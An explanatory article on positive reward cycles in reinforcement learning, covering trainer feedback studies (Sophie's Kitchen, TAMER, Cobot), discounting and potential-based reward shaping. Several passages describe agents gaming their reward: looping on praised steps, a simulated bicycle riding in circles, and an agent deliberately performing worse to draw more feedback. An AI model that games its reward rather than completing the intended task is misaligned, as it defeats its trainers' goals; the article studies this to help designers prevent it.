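# Positive reward cycles created by human trainers' anticipatory feedback

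## What changes when a person supplies an agent's reward?

A positive reward cycle is a repeatable sequence of actions that returns an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program, to its starting state with a net gain in reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from reward which actions to take. Researchers in this field knew of such cycles by the late 1990s from work on the extra reward that designers add to speed up learning. The cycles also appear when the reward comes from a person who watches the agent and praises or scolds it.

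*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an imaginary dog, Fido. His owner wants him to walk along a path into the house and keep off the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit every time he moves along the path toward the house. If Fido takes each biscuit as a sign that he has just done the right thing, he will eventually learn the whole walk. If he wants as many biscuits as he can get, he does better to walk up and down the path and never enter the house. He gets nothing for walking back, but he can then get more biscuits for walking forward again. The owner can break the cycle by saving the biscuit until he goes in, or by punishing the steps back severely enough to cancel the reward for the steps forward.

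### State, action and return

Reinforcement learning describes Fido's walk with a few terms. A state is the agent's situation, here Fido's place in the garden. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as moving one tile up, down, left or right. After each action, the agent receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward is a number that can be negative, so the term also covers punishment. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state.

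Most algorithms look for the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of future rewards, each weighted by how far off it is:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the action after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If Fido is three steps from the door and gets a biscuit worth 1 for each step, his return with γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. With γ = 1, every biscuit counts in full and the return is 3. With γ = 0, only the first biscuit counts and the return is 1. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of ways to train agents with human input, call an agent myopic as γ approaches 0 and farsighted as it approaches 1.

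The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy from then on. A farsighted agent may accept a poor reward now to reach a state of high value, as Fido does when he walks away from the house.

Usually a programmer writes the reward rule. In a maze, the rule can be as simple as 0 for the step that reaches the exit and −1 for every other step. With γ = 1, the shortest route has the highest return. The programmer can specify the goal without knowing the route, which is a large part of reinforcement learning's appeal. This works only if the agent looks ahead, because a myopic agent in the middle of the maze would find every step equally bad.

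### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

The maze is an episodic task. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, which may be a goal or a failure, and the next episode begins from a starting state that does not depend on how the last one ended. The agent may earn more reward in the new episode, but its algorithm does not count that reward in the return for actions in the old one. A continuing task has no terminal states, so every reward can count toward the actions that came before it.

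Whether the cut helps or harms depends on the sign of the reward. Under the −1 rule, each extra step lowers the agent's total, so ending the episode stops the loss. If 2 is added to every reward in the maze, a three-step route that earned −1 − 1 + 0 = −2 earns 4, and a five-step route that earned −4 earns 6, so the longer route now earns more. The differences between rewards are unchanged, but the agent now gains reward at every step, and exiting ends those gains.

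The same addition does no harm in a continuing task, one that never ends, if γ is below 1. Adding a constant c to every reward then raises the return of every policy by c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. By contrast, Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) describes an agent that reaches the goal of an episodic task as "exiting a world rich with positive reward".

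Designers have some freedom in how the agent's algorithm treats a task, because it need not match how the person watching sees it. Knox and Stone built two versions of a small maze that differed only in what followed the goal. In the episodic version, the episode ended at the goal. In the continuing version, stepping into the goal returned the agent to the start, and the algorithm credited reward from the next round to actions in the previous one, so reaching the goal gave access to more reward.

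### A person at the keyboard

In training by human reward, a person, rather than a programmed rule, supplies the reward. The trainer watches the agent act and presses one key for good and another for bad, which the agent receives as +1 and −1. In Knox and Stone's experiments, the trainers never learned these numbers, but they knew that pressing faster made the feedback stronger and that the agent could cope with a small delay. The software allowed for reaction time by crediting each press to what the agent had been doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier. From the presses it built a model that predicted the trainer's reward for any action in any state, and the agent maximised the return this model predicted.

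A trainer who supplies reward needs no programming skill and, unlike someone who teaches by demonstration, need not be able to perform the task. A person can also recognise good behaviour where nobody could write a rule for it, for example when users want a device to suit their own taste.

An early case was Cobot, a software agent that Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*. It operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and learned when to change the subject, introduce two users to each other, start a word game or keep quiet. Users could "reward" or "punish" it at any time, and it counted a hug or a spanking as a weaker reward or punishment. Between 10 May and 10 October 2000 Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. A few years later Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal at MIT had people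 without training in machine learning teach a simulated robot to cook, a project described on MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen* page. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether the reward that people give is compatible with the reward that the algorithms expect. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009, a framework in which the agent takes whichever action it predicts the trainer will reward most. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, does not model the trainer's reward; as Poole and Lee describe it, the feedback adjusts the policy directly.

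When a programmer writes the reward rule, the discount factor γ is rarely lower than 0.9. In earlier work with human trainers, Knox and Stone found values of 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for the simulated kitchen, 0.9 in two later projects and 0 for TAMER. Another project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was 200 steps off and counted for about 0.134 of its size. People who trained agents by human reward had been choosing short-sighted agents, without remarking on the pattern or stating a reason for it.

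### The agent's objective and the trainer's

Knox and Stone's proposed reason rests on a distinction between two objectives. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and the agent has no access to it. The learning objective is what the agent's algorithm maximises. The designer chooses it, for instance the sum of future human reward, discounted at γ = 0.99, in an episodic task. Knox and Stone give the example of a woman who teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding only the actions that fit this aim. Her task objective is for the robot to reach her. If the learning objective is the total of her future reward, the robot has the same incentive as Fido.

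An agent can therefore do well on the learning objective and badly on the task objective, and Knox and Stone report many agents that did. The dog on the path has successfully learned which behaviour earns the most reward, and a more powerful learning algorithm would only learn it sooner. Someone who judged such an agent by the reward it collected would think the training had succeeded.

The two measures diverged in the opposite direction for Cobot, whose average reward fell over the five months of training even though its behaviour came to match the preferences of users who had expressed clear ones. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was an inadequate measure of performance in this setting, partly because people grew bored with things they had once liked and partly because satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

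Knox and Stone argue that designers should choose a learning objective that suits the reward people naturally give, rather than rely on trainers to adjust. They acknowledge that trainers can follow instructions and seem to adapt to the agent. But avoiding every positive reward cycle in a task might require trainers to give reward in a way that feels severely unnatural, and Knox and Stone doubt that instruction and practice will always be enough. Ho and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the assumption that a trainer's reward is a quantity to maximise. They argue that people use reward mainly to tell the learner which actions are right.

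### What discounting does

People who train an agent by reward tend to praise each step that looks like progress toward the goal, and they praise more than they punish. In an episodic task, an agent that gives future reward nearly full weight (a discount factor γ near 1) can collect more reward by repeating the praised steps than by finishing. In both episodic tasks that Knox and Stone studied, a maze and a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, performance fell as γ rose toward 1.

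Heavy discounting protects an agent from the loops, which are a risk when it hardly discounts at all. Discounting gives future rewards less weight, and a loop is worthwhile only because of future rewards. Fido's step away from the house brings no reward now and makes sense only because of the biscuits that come after it. With γ = 0 those biscuits do not count, so in each state Fido compares the immediate rewards, finds a biscuit for the step forward and none for the step back, and walks to the door.

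Some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. Knox and Stone use "discount rate" for how steeply the weight of a reward falls with delay, so a high γ is a low discount rate, and they attribute the problem to "low discounting (i.e., high discount factors)". Ho and colleagues call γ itself the "discount rate" and write that it must be high enough for later rewards to offset earlier punishments. Both describe the same effect, but a reader who combines Knox and Stone's phrase with Ho and colleagues' definition will wrongly conclude that agents repeat these cycles because they give too little weight to future rewards.

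Heavy discounting protects against positive reward cycles, but a myopic agent cannot work out a route from a reward at the goal, so the trainer has to teach the right action in state after state, which Knox and Stone call micromanaging. Heavy discounting also doesn't correct poor feedback. If the owner gives Fido a biscuit for any step along the path, in either direction, a Fido with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer the step toward the house.

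## What do people reward when they train an agent?

Fido's owner gives him a biscuit on the path, before she knows whether he will go into the house. Her feedback is anticipatory because it is based on what she expects to happen. Trainers can anticipate in more than one way, and some ways produce positive reward cycles more easily than others.

### Prompts, forecasts and comparisons

Sometimes a trainer gives reward before an action to prompt it. A dog owner might praise Fido as he looks at the door, hoping that he will go through it. An agent that learns in the usual way cannot connect that praise with a future action, so it attributes the praise to whatever it did last.

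A trainer can also reward an action after it happens because she expects it to lead to the goal. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, designed their agents on the assumption that a person who evaluates behaviour considers its long-term effects, so her feedback already contains her full judgement. On this view, human reward is more like a noisy estimate of the return than the reward for a single step. The trainer's forecast can be wrong if she misunderstands the task or misjudges what the agent will do next.

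People also act on such forecasts when they aren't giving rewards. Knox and colleagues mention a study in which people taught a robot what it could do with various objects. The teachers often took the object away before the robot finished moving, possibly because they could see the rest of the movement would achieve nothing.

Finally, a trainer may compare an action with what the learner usually does. The first time Fido turns onto the path without a tug on the lead, his owner is delighted, but a month later she barely notices. Her expectations matter here too, but they are about Fido's ability, not what his action will lead to.

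Knox and colleagues describe the trainer's feedback as a function H(s, a), which gives one number for each action a in each state s. Feedback that forecasts an action's results fits this description as long as the trainer's view of the task stays the same, but feedback that compares the action with the learner's usual behavior does not, because the same action in the same state earns less as the learner improves. Knox and Stone allow for some drift by giving recent feedback more weight in their model of the trainer, because they think a trainer's standards change during a session. MacGlashan and colleagues, who designed COACH, later tested whether feedback depends on the learner's current policy.

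Reward given as a forecast is the most likely source of positive reward cycles, because the trainer gives the same reward each time the agent repeats a promising step. Reward based on comparison should fade with repetition. The effect of reward given as a prompt depends on which action comes before it.

### Baking a cake with Sophie

Most of the evidence on prompts comes from the kitchen study that Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal published in 2006 and expanded into a journal article in 2008. They wanted to know how people use reward when it is their only means of teaching.

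The learner is Sophie, a simulated robot that stands in a kitchen between a shelf, a table and an oven. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use one object on another. It can hold only one object at a time. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. To bake a cake, Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence takes 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1. Every step short of the goal gives a reward of −0.04, which favours short routes.

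Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each action, the algorithm updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the new state, and the "max" term is the highest estimate for any action a′ available in that state. The learning rate α, 0.3 in this study, controls how far each result moves the estimate. The discount factor γ was 0.75.

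Eighteen people played the game in the laboratory. They rated their own expertise in machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The experimenters explained that players could not tell Sophie what to do or move anything themselves, but could send feedback at any time. Players dragged the mouse up to make a green box, which sent positive feedback, or down to make a red box, which sent negative feedback. A larger box sent stronger feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1. According to MIT Media Lab, all but one of the players taught Sophie the task.

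Players could also click on an object to attach a message to it, which the instructions described as a way of telling Sophie what the feedback was about. The learning algorithm ignored the object and treated every message as reward for the last action, so the feature's only use was to show what players meant.

Many players' feedback about objects did not refer to the last action. For 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of these messages concerned the object that Sophie, the robot, had just used. In interviews, several players said they were indicating what they wanted it to use next.

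The researchers then looked at positive messages about the bowl or tray sent while it sat empty on the shelf. These could not be praise for something Sophie had done, because no good sequence of actions puts an empty bowl or tray back there. Fifteen of the 18 players sent at least one such message. This is strong evidence that most people tried to prompt the robot, although the instructions had described the messages as feedback.

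A reward meant as a prompt can teach the wrong thing. Suppose Sophie puts the flour back on the shelf and the player rewards the empty bowl with +1, meaning that Sophie should pick it up. If all the estimates start at 0 and we ignore the small penalty for each step, the algorithm raises the estimate for putting the flour back to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The next time Sophie picks up the flour in the same situation, the estimate for that action rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.0675, because it leads to a state where a rewarded action is available. The player wanted the bowl on the table, but Sophie now has a slight incentive to pick up the flour and put it back.

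### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal next gave people another way to prompt Sophie. In a new version of the game, players could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, which the instructions explained as "Pay attention to this!" Before each action, Sophie waited 1.5 seconds for such a message. If one came, the robot chose at random among the actions that involved that object. The left button still gave reward, but this version dropped the earlier object messages.

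One expert user first trained 20 agents on a simplified task, half of them with guidance, and gave a reward after every action. The guided agents needed 30% fewer attempts and 39% fewer actions to learn. The researchers then recruited ordinary players and compared those who could give both guidance and reward with those who could give only reward.

| Average per player | Reward only | Reward and guidance |
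|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 124.4 | 62.7 |
| Share of time on or near a short route | 60.3% | 72.4% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The last row gives the share of time Sophie spent in states on at least one route to the goal that never doubles back and is at most 25% longer than the shortest route.

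The improvement has two possible causes. Guidance gave the robot more information, since a click on the right object rules out most of the wrong actions. It may also have made the rewards more accurate, if players stopped using praise as a prompt once they had a better way to direct the robot. The table only covers how fast Sophie learned, so it can't be used to separate the two effects.

People also guided the robot better when they could see what it was about to do. In a web version with more than 75 players, some saw Sophie look at the objects it was considering before it acted, and it looked around for longer when it was less certain. These players gave an average of 48% of their guidance when three or more actions seemed equally good to the robot, compared with 36% for players who did not see this behaviour. They gave a smaller share when three or fewer actions seemed equally good, 79%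 compared with 85%. Both measures include cases with exactly three such actions.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback for a Social Learning Agent* that punishment, too, is about both the past action and what the trainer wants next. Praise marks an action as good, while a scolding marks it as bad and also suggests that the learner should get out of the situation it has created.

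They tested this idea with another change to Sophie. After a reward below −0.25, the robot reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. The reward still updated the estimates. In a comparison with 97 web players, this change cut the average number of failed attempts from 6.94 to 4.37 and the number of actions before the first success from about 209 to 165. The total number of actions also fell, from about 256 to 224, but that difference was not statistically significant. The result supports the idea that a scolding carries information about the next action, although reversing a bad move might help a learner regardless of what the person meant.

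### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a player's reward messages in the original kitchen study were positive. The researchers first suspected that players were praising the robot, Sophie, because it was improving, so they looked at the first quarter of each session, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Knox and Stone report in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that even then, 16 of the 18 players gave more positive than negative reward.

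One plausible explanation for the surplus of positive feedback is that people treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement. Some players said they thought positive feedback was better for learning. Part of the surplus may also come from players using positive feedback to prompt the robot's next action. A player who wants the robot to pick up the bowl will naturally send a positive message, whatever the robot has just done.

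Knox and Stone checked whether the pattern held elsewhere by examining existing records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, which take whichever action they predict the trainer will reward most. Of these people, 27 had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley. In total over the whole session, 45 of the 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative.

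This result is more consistent than the kitchen study's, but it measures something slightly different. The kitchen figures count messages, whatever their strength, and the first-quarter figure covers the stage when the learner was at its worst. Knox and Stone's totals take strength into account and cover the whole session, including any late stage when a well-trained agent deserved its praise. The kitchen study is therefore better evidence that people praise a learner before it is competent, and the reanalysis is better evidence that nearly every trainer gives a net surplus of praise, in different tasks.

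Neither result shows that a given trainer has created a loop. A surplus of praise over a whole session makes it more likely that some repeatable route gives a net positive reward, and Knox and Stone use it as evidence of this. But a trainer who praises 70% of the time could still prevent such loops by heavily punishing each step back, while one who mostly scolds could create a loop by praising a particular step and saying nothing when the agent undoes it. Which steps a trainer rewards or punishes therefore matters as well as the overall balance, and experiments in which people trained a virtual dog looked at this directly.

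### How feedback changes over a session

Cobot's users gave less reward as the months went by, partly out of boredom. Thomaz and Breazeal expected a similar decline in their kitchen game, but the rate of feedback rose over the first three quarters of training. Players averaged 0.77 rewards per action across the whole session (standard deviation 0.18), and by the third quarter more of them were approaching or passing one reward per action.

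The interviews suggest why. Many players said that at some point they had concluded that their feedback was helping, and they then gave more of it. They also noticed that Sophie seemed to improve in jumps. A Q-learning agent looks this way from outside because it explores almost at random and shows what it has learned only when it starts again after a failure. Many players also tried the object messages early on and later dropped them, having correctly noticed that these "did not seem to be working".

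The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the reason for the opposite trends. The people around Cobot had come to talk to each other. Sophie's players came for a single session with a definite goal, and they gave rewards about fifteen times as often. People who come to teach may well keep giving rewards as long as they see results, while people who happen to be present comment when something strikes them.

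Knox and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They expected people who knew they were teaching to cut their feedback sharply once the agent seemed to be doing reasonably well. They had undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin give feedback to a Tetris-playing agent. Twenty-seven students knew the agent was learning from them. Another 30 believed they were criticising a recording of an agent that had learned earlier.

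Students could give feedback on each piece the agent placed until it placed the next one. One key was positive and the other negative, and repeated presses strengthened the feedback up to a limit of 4 in either direction. To measure how well the students taught, the researchers froze what the agent had learned after every 80 pieces and let it play 20 games. Contrary to their expectations, the student's role made little difference to how often students gave feedback or how well the agents played. The researchers suggest that the students may have given much the same feedback in both roles, or that the agents may have coped with whatever differences there were.

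In a second experiment, the agent began to choose moves it rated as worse when the student training it gave feedback less often. These students gave more feedback overall than students whose agents did not do this. The effect on the agent's eventual skill was unclear.

This result shows that an agent can influence how much feedback it gets by changing how well it performs, which matters if the agent maximises reward. The extra feedback may be scolding rather than praise. But if trainers take good performance for granted and applaud a recovery, an agent that counts future reward could get more of it by alternating between failure and recovery than by performing well throughout. Fido would have a reason to wander off the path so that his owner would praise him for coming back. Knox and colleagues had agents play badly on purpose to keep people engaged. They did not test for this effect, and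 their agents considered only the next reward.

Other evidence suggests that people do adjust to the learner's record. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spoke to a robot while teaching it and varied their vocal input according to how it had performed so far. In another, people taught an agent that a person secretly controlled. They could give feedback, demonstrate, teach by example or test its skills, and no one used feedback alone. Of the teachers who gave feedback, 58% did so only after a test, which suggests they were assessing what the agent had learned more than responding to each step.

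### Limits of the evidence

The size of the surplus depends partly on the values designers assign to positive and negative feedback. Knox and Stone assign +1 and −1 to their two keys and call this choice intuitive but not infallible. If 70% of a trainer's key presses are positive, the average press is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 under that rule. If a negative press counted as −3, the average would be 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Nobody knows how many approving presses a person regards as equal to one disapproving press, so the frequency of praise is easier to interpret than the total reward. Sophie's players could set the strength of each message themselves, but the 69.8% counts messages regardless of strength.

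The instructions and interface also affect how people give rewards. Players in the kitchen study could click on an object, and the instructions suggested that a click meant "this is what I'm talking about". This may have encouraged them to point at what they wanted next. Of the 18 players, 15 tried it, which shows that people readily use a reward signal as a prompt when the interface lets them. The study doesn't show how often people do this with two plain keys, where a prompt is hard to tell apart from late praise.

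The trainers are also a narrow group. The original kitchen study had 18 players, some of whom knew the field. The Tetris trainers were students at one university, and the later kitchen experiments relied partly on anonymous web players. Recent research has begun to include children. In a doctoral thesis on children who teach robots, Tarakli (2026) argues that making the robots adaptive learners also improves the children's learning experience. In a classroom, then, the person giving the reward may have aims beyond the robot's performance, and praise could serve those too.

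In live training, a generous trainer and a strict one soon face different agents, because each agent has learned from the feedback it received. A difference between the trainers' later rewards could therefore come from their habits or from the agents' behaviour. Showing every trainer the same recorded behaviour would remove this problem, but trainers could then no longer see their feedback take effect, and the kitchen players said that seeing this had made them give more feedback.

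The most serious limit of this evidence on loops is that all 46 trainers in Knox and Stone's reanalysis taught agents that considered only immediate reward, while Sophie discounted future reward by a factor of 0.75. Knox and Stone strongly suspect that trainers adjust to the algorithm, so that people give a myopic agent more reward for what it has just done. Because myopic agents do not act to earn later praise, these trainers had little chance to discover that their praise could support a loop, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that exploited one.

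## How does reward for progress turn into a loop?

Suppose Fido's walk consists of two tiles leading to a door, and he is on the near tile, one step from the door. Going in earns him 5 and ends the episode. Stepping back to the far tile earns nothing, and stepping forward again earns 1. His owner's scheme looks sensible because it rewards progress, gives five times as much reward for success, and never rewards a step away from the door.

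If Fido steps back and forth forever, he earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. His return is

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 4.74, slightly less than the 5 he gets for going in. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 49.75. Looping is worth more than going in when γ is above about 0.905. The last column of the table shows the same loop when the owner takes away 0.5 for each step back.

| Discount factor γ | Going in | Looping forever | Looping, with a penalty of 0.5 for each step back |
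|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.74 | 2.11 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.74 | 4.62 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 49.75 | 24.62 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 499.75 | 249.62 |
| 1 | 5 | no limit | no limit |

When γ is below 1, Fido's best policy is either to go through the door at once or to circle forever. Going straight in is worth 5, while one circuit followed by the door is worth γ + 5γ², which is 4.95 at γ = 0.9 and 5.89 at γ = 0.99. After each circuit he is back on the near tile with the same choice, so if one circuit beats going straight in, another one does too.

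At γ = 1, n circuits followed by the door earn n + 5, so each extra circuit adds 1. A larger prize doesn't change this because, as Knox and Stone point out, reaching the goal ends the flow of reward, so its return is finite, while the return from the loop is infinite. A time limit doesn't remove the problem either. With 21 steps left and no discounting, Fido does best to make 10 circuits and go in on the last step, for a total of 15.

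The threshold of 0.905 depends on the owner giving a larger reward for going in than for other steps forward. If the owner gives 1 for both, as a trainer with a single approval key might, looping is the better choice whenever γ is above 0.618.

Fido can end up looping without foreseeing an endless series of biscuits. Suppose γ = 0.99 and he already knows that the near tile is worth 5, because he has gone in before. Stepping back and forward and then going in is worth 5.89, so his estimate for the near tile rises to 5.89. Repeating the calculation with the new estimate gives 6.76, and further repetitions bring it to 49.75, while going in is still worth 5.

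### Two definitions of a positive reward cycle

At γ = 0.9, Fido gains 0.9 from each circuit but still goes in. Whether this counts as a positive reward cycle depends on the definition. In their main text, Ho and colleagues require only that the discounted rewards around the loop sum to more than zero, which is true of Fido's loop at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

Under the stricter definition in their appendix, the looping route must depart from the behaviour the teacher wants and earn more than that behaviour would. Fido's loop meets this test at 0.99 but not at 0.9. Ho and colleagues then prove that if such a cycle exists, a teacher with fixed feedback cannot teach the target behaviour to a reward-maximising learner. This is because the target behaviour does not have the highest return in the state where the cycle begins, so a learner that finds the highest return will settle on something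 else.

With the broad definition, you can spot a risk in a trainer's feedback without knowing how the agent discounts future rewards. The strict definition covers only the cycles that keep the agent from reaching the goal.

### What it takes to stop the loop

If the owner takes away c for each step back, the loop is worth (γ − c)/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99, a loop with a penalty of 0.5 is still worth 24.6. That penalty raises the value of γ above which looping beats the door only from 0.905 to about 0.954. The gain from a circuit disappears only when c is at least γ. With a prize of 5 and γ = 0.99, a slightly smaller penalty is enough, since anything above 0.89 makes the loop worth less than the door. In either case, she has to punish the retreat almost as strongly as she praised the advance.

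The trainer could also give less praise for each step forward. At γ = 0.99, a prize of 5 is worth more than the loop only if a step forward earns less than about 0.10, a fiftieth of the prize.

The learner's own preferences also affect whether it loops. If every step, in either direction, carries an effort penalty of 0.5 for Fido, the loop is worth −0.25 and going in is worth 4.5. When the same penalty applied only on the way back, the loop was still worth far more than going in. Ho and colleagues set such penalties to zero in their analysis, so a learner that dislikes wasted effort would be somewhat less prone to looping than their model implies.

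A trainer can create a loop even if she punishes every wrong step as strongly as she praises every right one, because the learner can return to the start by a different route. Ho and colleagues describe a garden of nine tiles, with the start at the bottom left, the door at the top right and flowerbeds on the four tiles at the bottom right. A dog, Fido, should go up, up, right and right. Suppose he instead goes up, up and right, then down into the flowerbed, down again, and left onto the starting tile. If each right step earns 1 and each wrong step earns −1, he gets 3 on the path, −2 in the flowerbed and 1 for leaving it, so he returns to the start with a total of 2.

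### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of such a loop, which involved no human trainer, comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). A program learned to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Because an unskilled rider seldom reaches the distant goal, Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded the program for riding towards it, a technique called reward shaping.

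In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm did not punish the agent for riding away from the goal. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while riding away. They noted that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

Klassen's (2016) course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, without discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right earns 2 and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. The bicycle can then earn more by repeating these two steps indefinitely than by going to the goal.

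Like the praise from Fido's owner, the designer's reward encourages progress but does not penalize retreat. Knox and Stone cite the bicycle work as an earlier discussion of the problem, and say that to their knowledge nobody had connected it to reward given by people.

### Extra reward that cannot create a loop

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to add reward for progress that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

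F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the shaping reward is the discounted score of the state the agent enters minus the score of the state it leaves. The agent therefore gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses reward when it moves back.

The method works because the payments cancel along any route. On the first step, from s₀ to s₁, the agent receives γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). On the second it receives γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which one step of discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at each later state. After n steps, the total is

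γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the route never ends and γ is below 1, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term as long as the scores stay within some limit. If the route ends, the first term is zero as long as the end state has a score of zero. Every route from s₀ then collects exactly −Φ(s₀) in extra reward, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best.

As Klassen notes, the same subtraction applies to every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. When γ = 1, γⁿ does not shrink as n grows, so for that case the proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end state.

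Applied to Fido, the natural score is minus the distance to the door. The door has a score of 0, the near tile −1 and the far tile −2. At γ = 0.99 the extra rewards are:

- stepping back: 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98
- stepping forward: 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = +1.01
- going in: 0.99 × 0 + 1 = +1

One circuit from the near tile earns −0.98 + 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.0199, so circling forever earns 0.0199/(1 − 0.99²) = 1. Going in also earns 1 in extra reward, so the extra reward no longer favours either choice. Adding the prize of 5 makes going in worth 6 in total, compared with 1 for looping forever.

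Because of the 0.0199, this harmless loop still counts as a positive reward cycle under the broad definition. That amount exactly offsets what Fido loses by receiving the 1 at the door two steps later, since 0.0199 + 0.99² × 1 = 1. The loop doesn't count under the strict definition, because Fido earns more by going in.

The choice of Φ affects only the speed of learning. Klassen observes that if Φ equaled each state's value under the best policy, learning would be easy, because the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. Designers don't know these values, so they estimate them. For a grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated the number of steps remaining as roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and set Φ to the negative of that number.

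### The score of the end state

The end state's score has to be zero, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the owner subtracts 10 from every score, so the door has −10, the near tile −11 and the far tile −12. The differences between the scores don't change, but at γ = 0.99 going in from the near tile now brings 0.99 × (−10) + 11 = 1.1 in extra reward, while looping forever brings 11. Even with the prize of 5, going in brings only 6.1, so Fido stays outside.

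*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this exception for episodic tasks, where an episode can stop in a state with any score. It credits the remedy, a score of zero for every terminal state, to a 2017 paper by Grzes. With this remedy, if a task gives reward only at the goal, all episodes that stop short of it have the same return, however close they came. The method in the 2023 paper therefore drops the zero requirement to learn faster, and loses the guarantee. When a program learns the scores instead of receiving them from a designer, nothing ensures that the end score is zero, so the designer must impose it, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

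### In what sense the formula is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem also has a converse. Course slides from Brown University (2024) start with the undiscounted case, where the extra rewards around every closed loop must add up to zero. They describe the general version of this rule as both sufficient and necessary for leaving the best policy unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential-based shaping to conservative fields in physics. Height is a familiar example, since a walker who returns to the starting point by any route has climbed as far as they have descended.

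The formula is necessary to guarantee that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the layout and the ordinary reward are. For any extra reward of another form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy, though it may do no harm in others. If Fido got a reward of 100 for going in, he would go in at γ = 0.99 even with a free retreat, because the loop is worth only 49.75. The owner knows this only because she knows the prize, the layout and the discount factor.

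A designer who knows more about the task can allow more changes to the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, a larger set than potential-based shaping allows.

### A bonus for every step

A trainer may reward every step, regardless of direction. Suppose she gives 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99. An agent that finishes an episodic task in 10 steps collects a discounted total of 4.8, while one that never finishes collects 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Knox and Stone use the same figures for a loop with an average reward of 0.5 per step, and note that 50 may exceed the return of any path to the goal despite the trainer's best efforts.

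The final step would need an extra reward of 49.5 to make finishing worthwhile, because the agent loses that much when the bonuses stop. This holds from any distance.

In a continuing task every policy collects the same 50, so the best policy stays the best.

The potential formula explains the difference. If every state has a score of −50, each step earns 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5, so a constant bonus is a form of potential-based shaping. The guarantee holds in a continuing task because there is no end state. In an episodic task, the end state must have a score of zero, so the bonus for the final step would have to be 50 rather than 0.5. The missing 49.5 is the extra prize calculated above.

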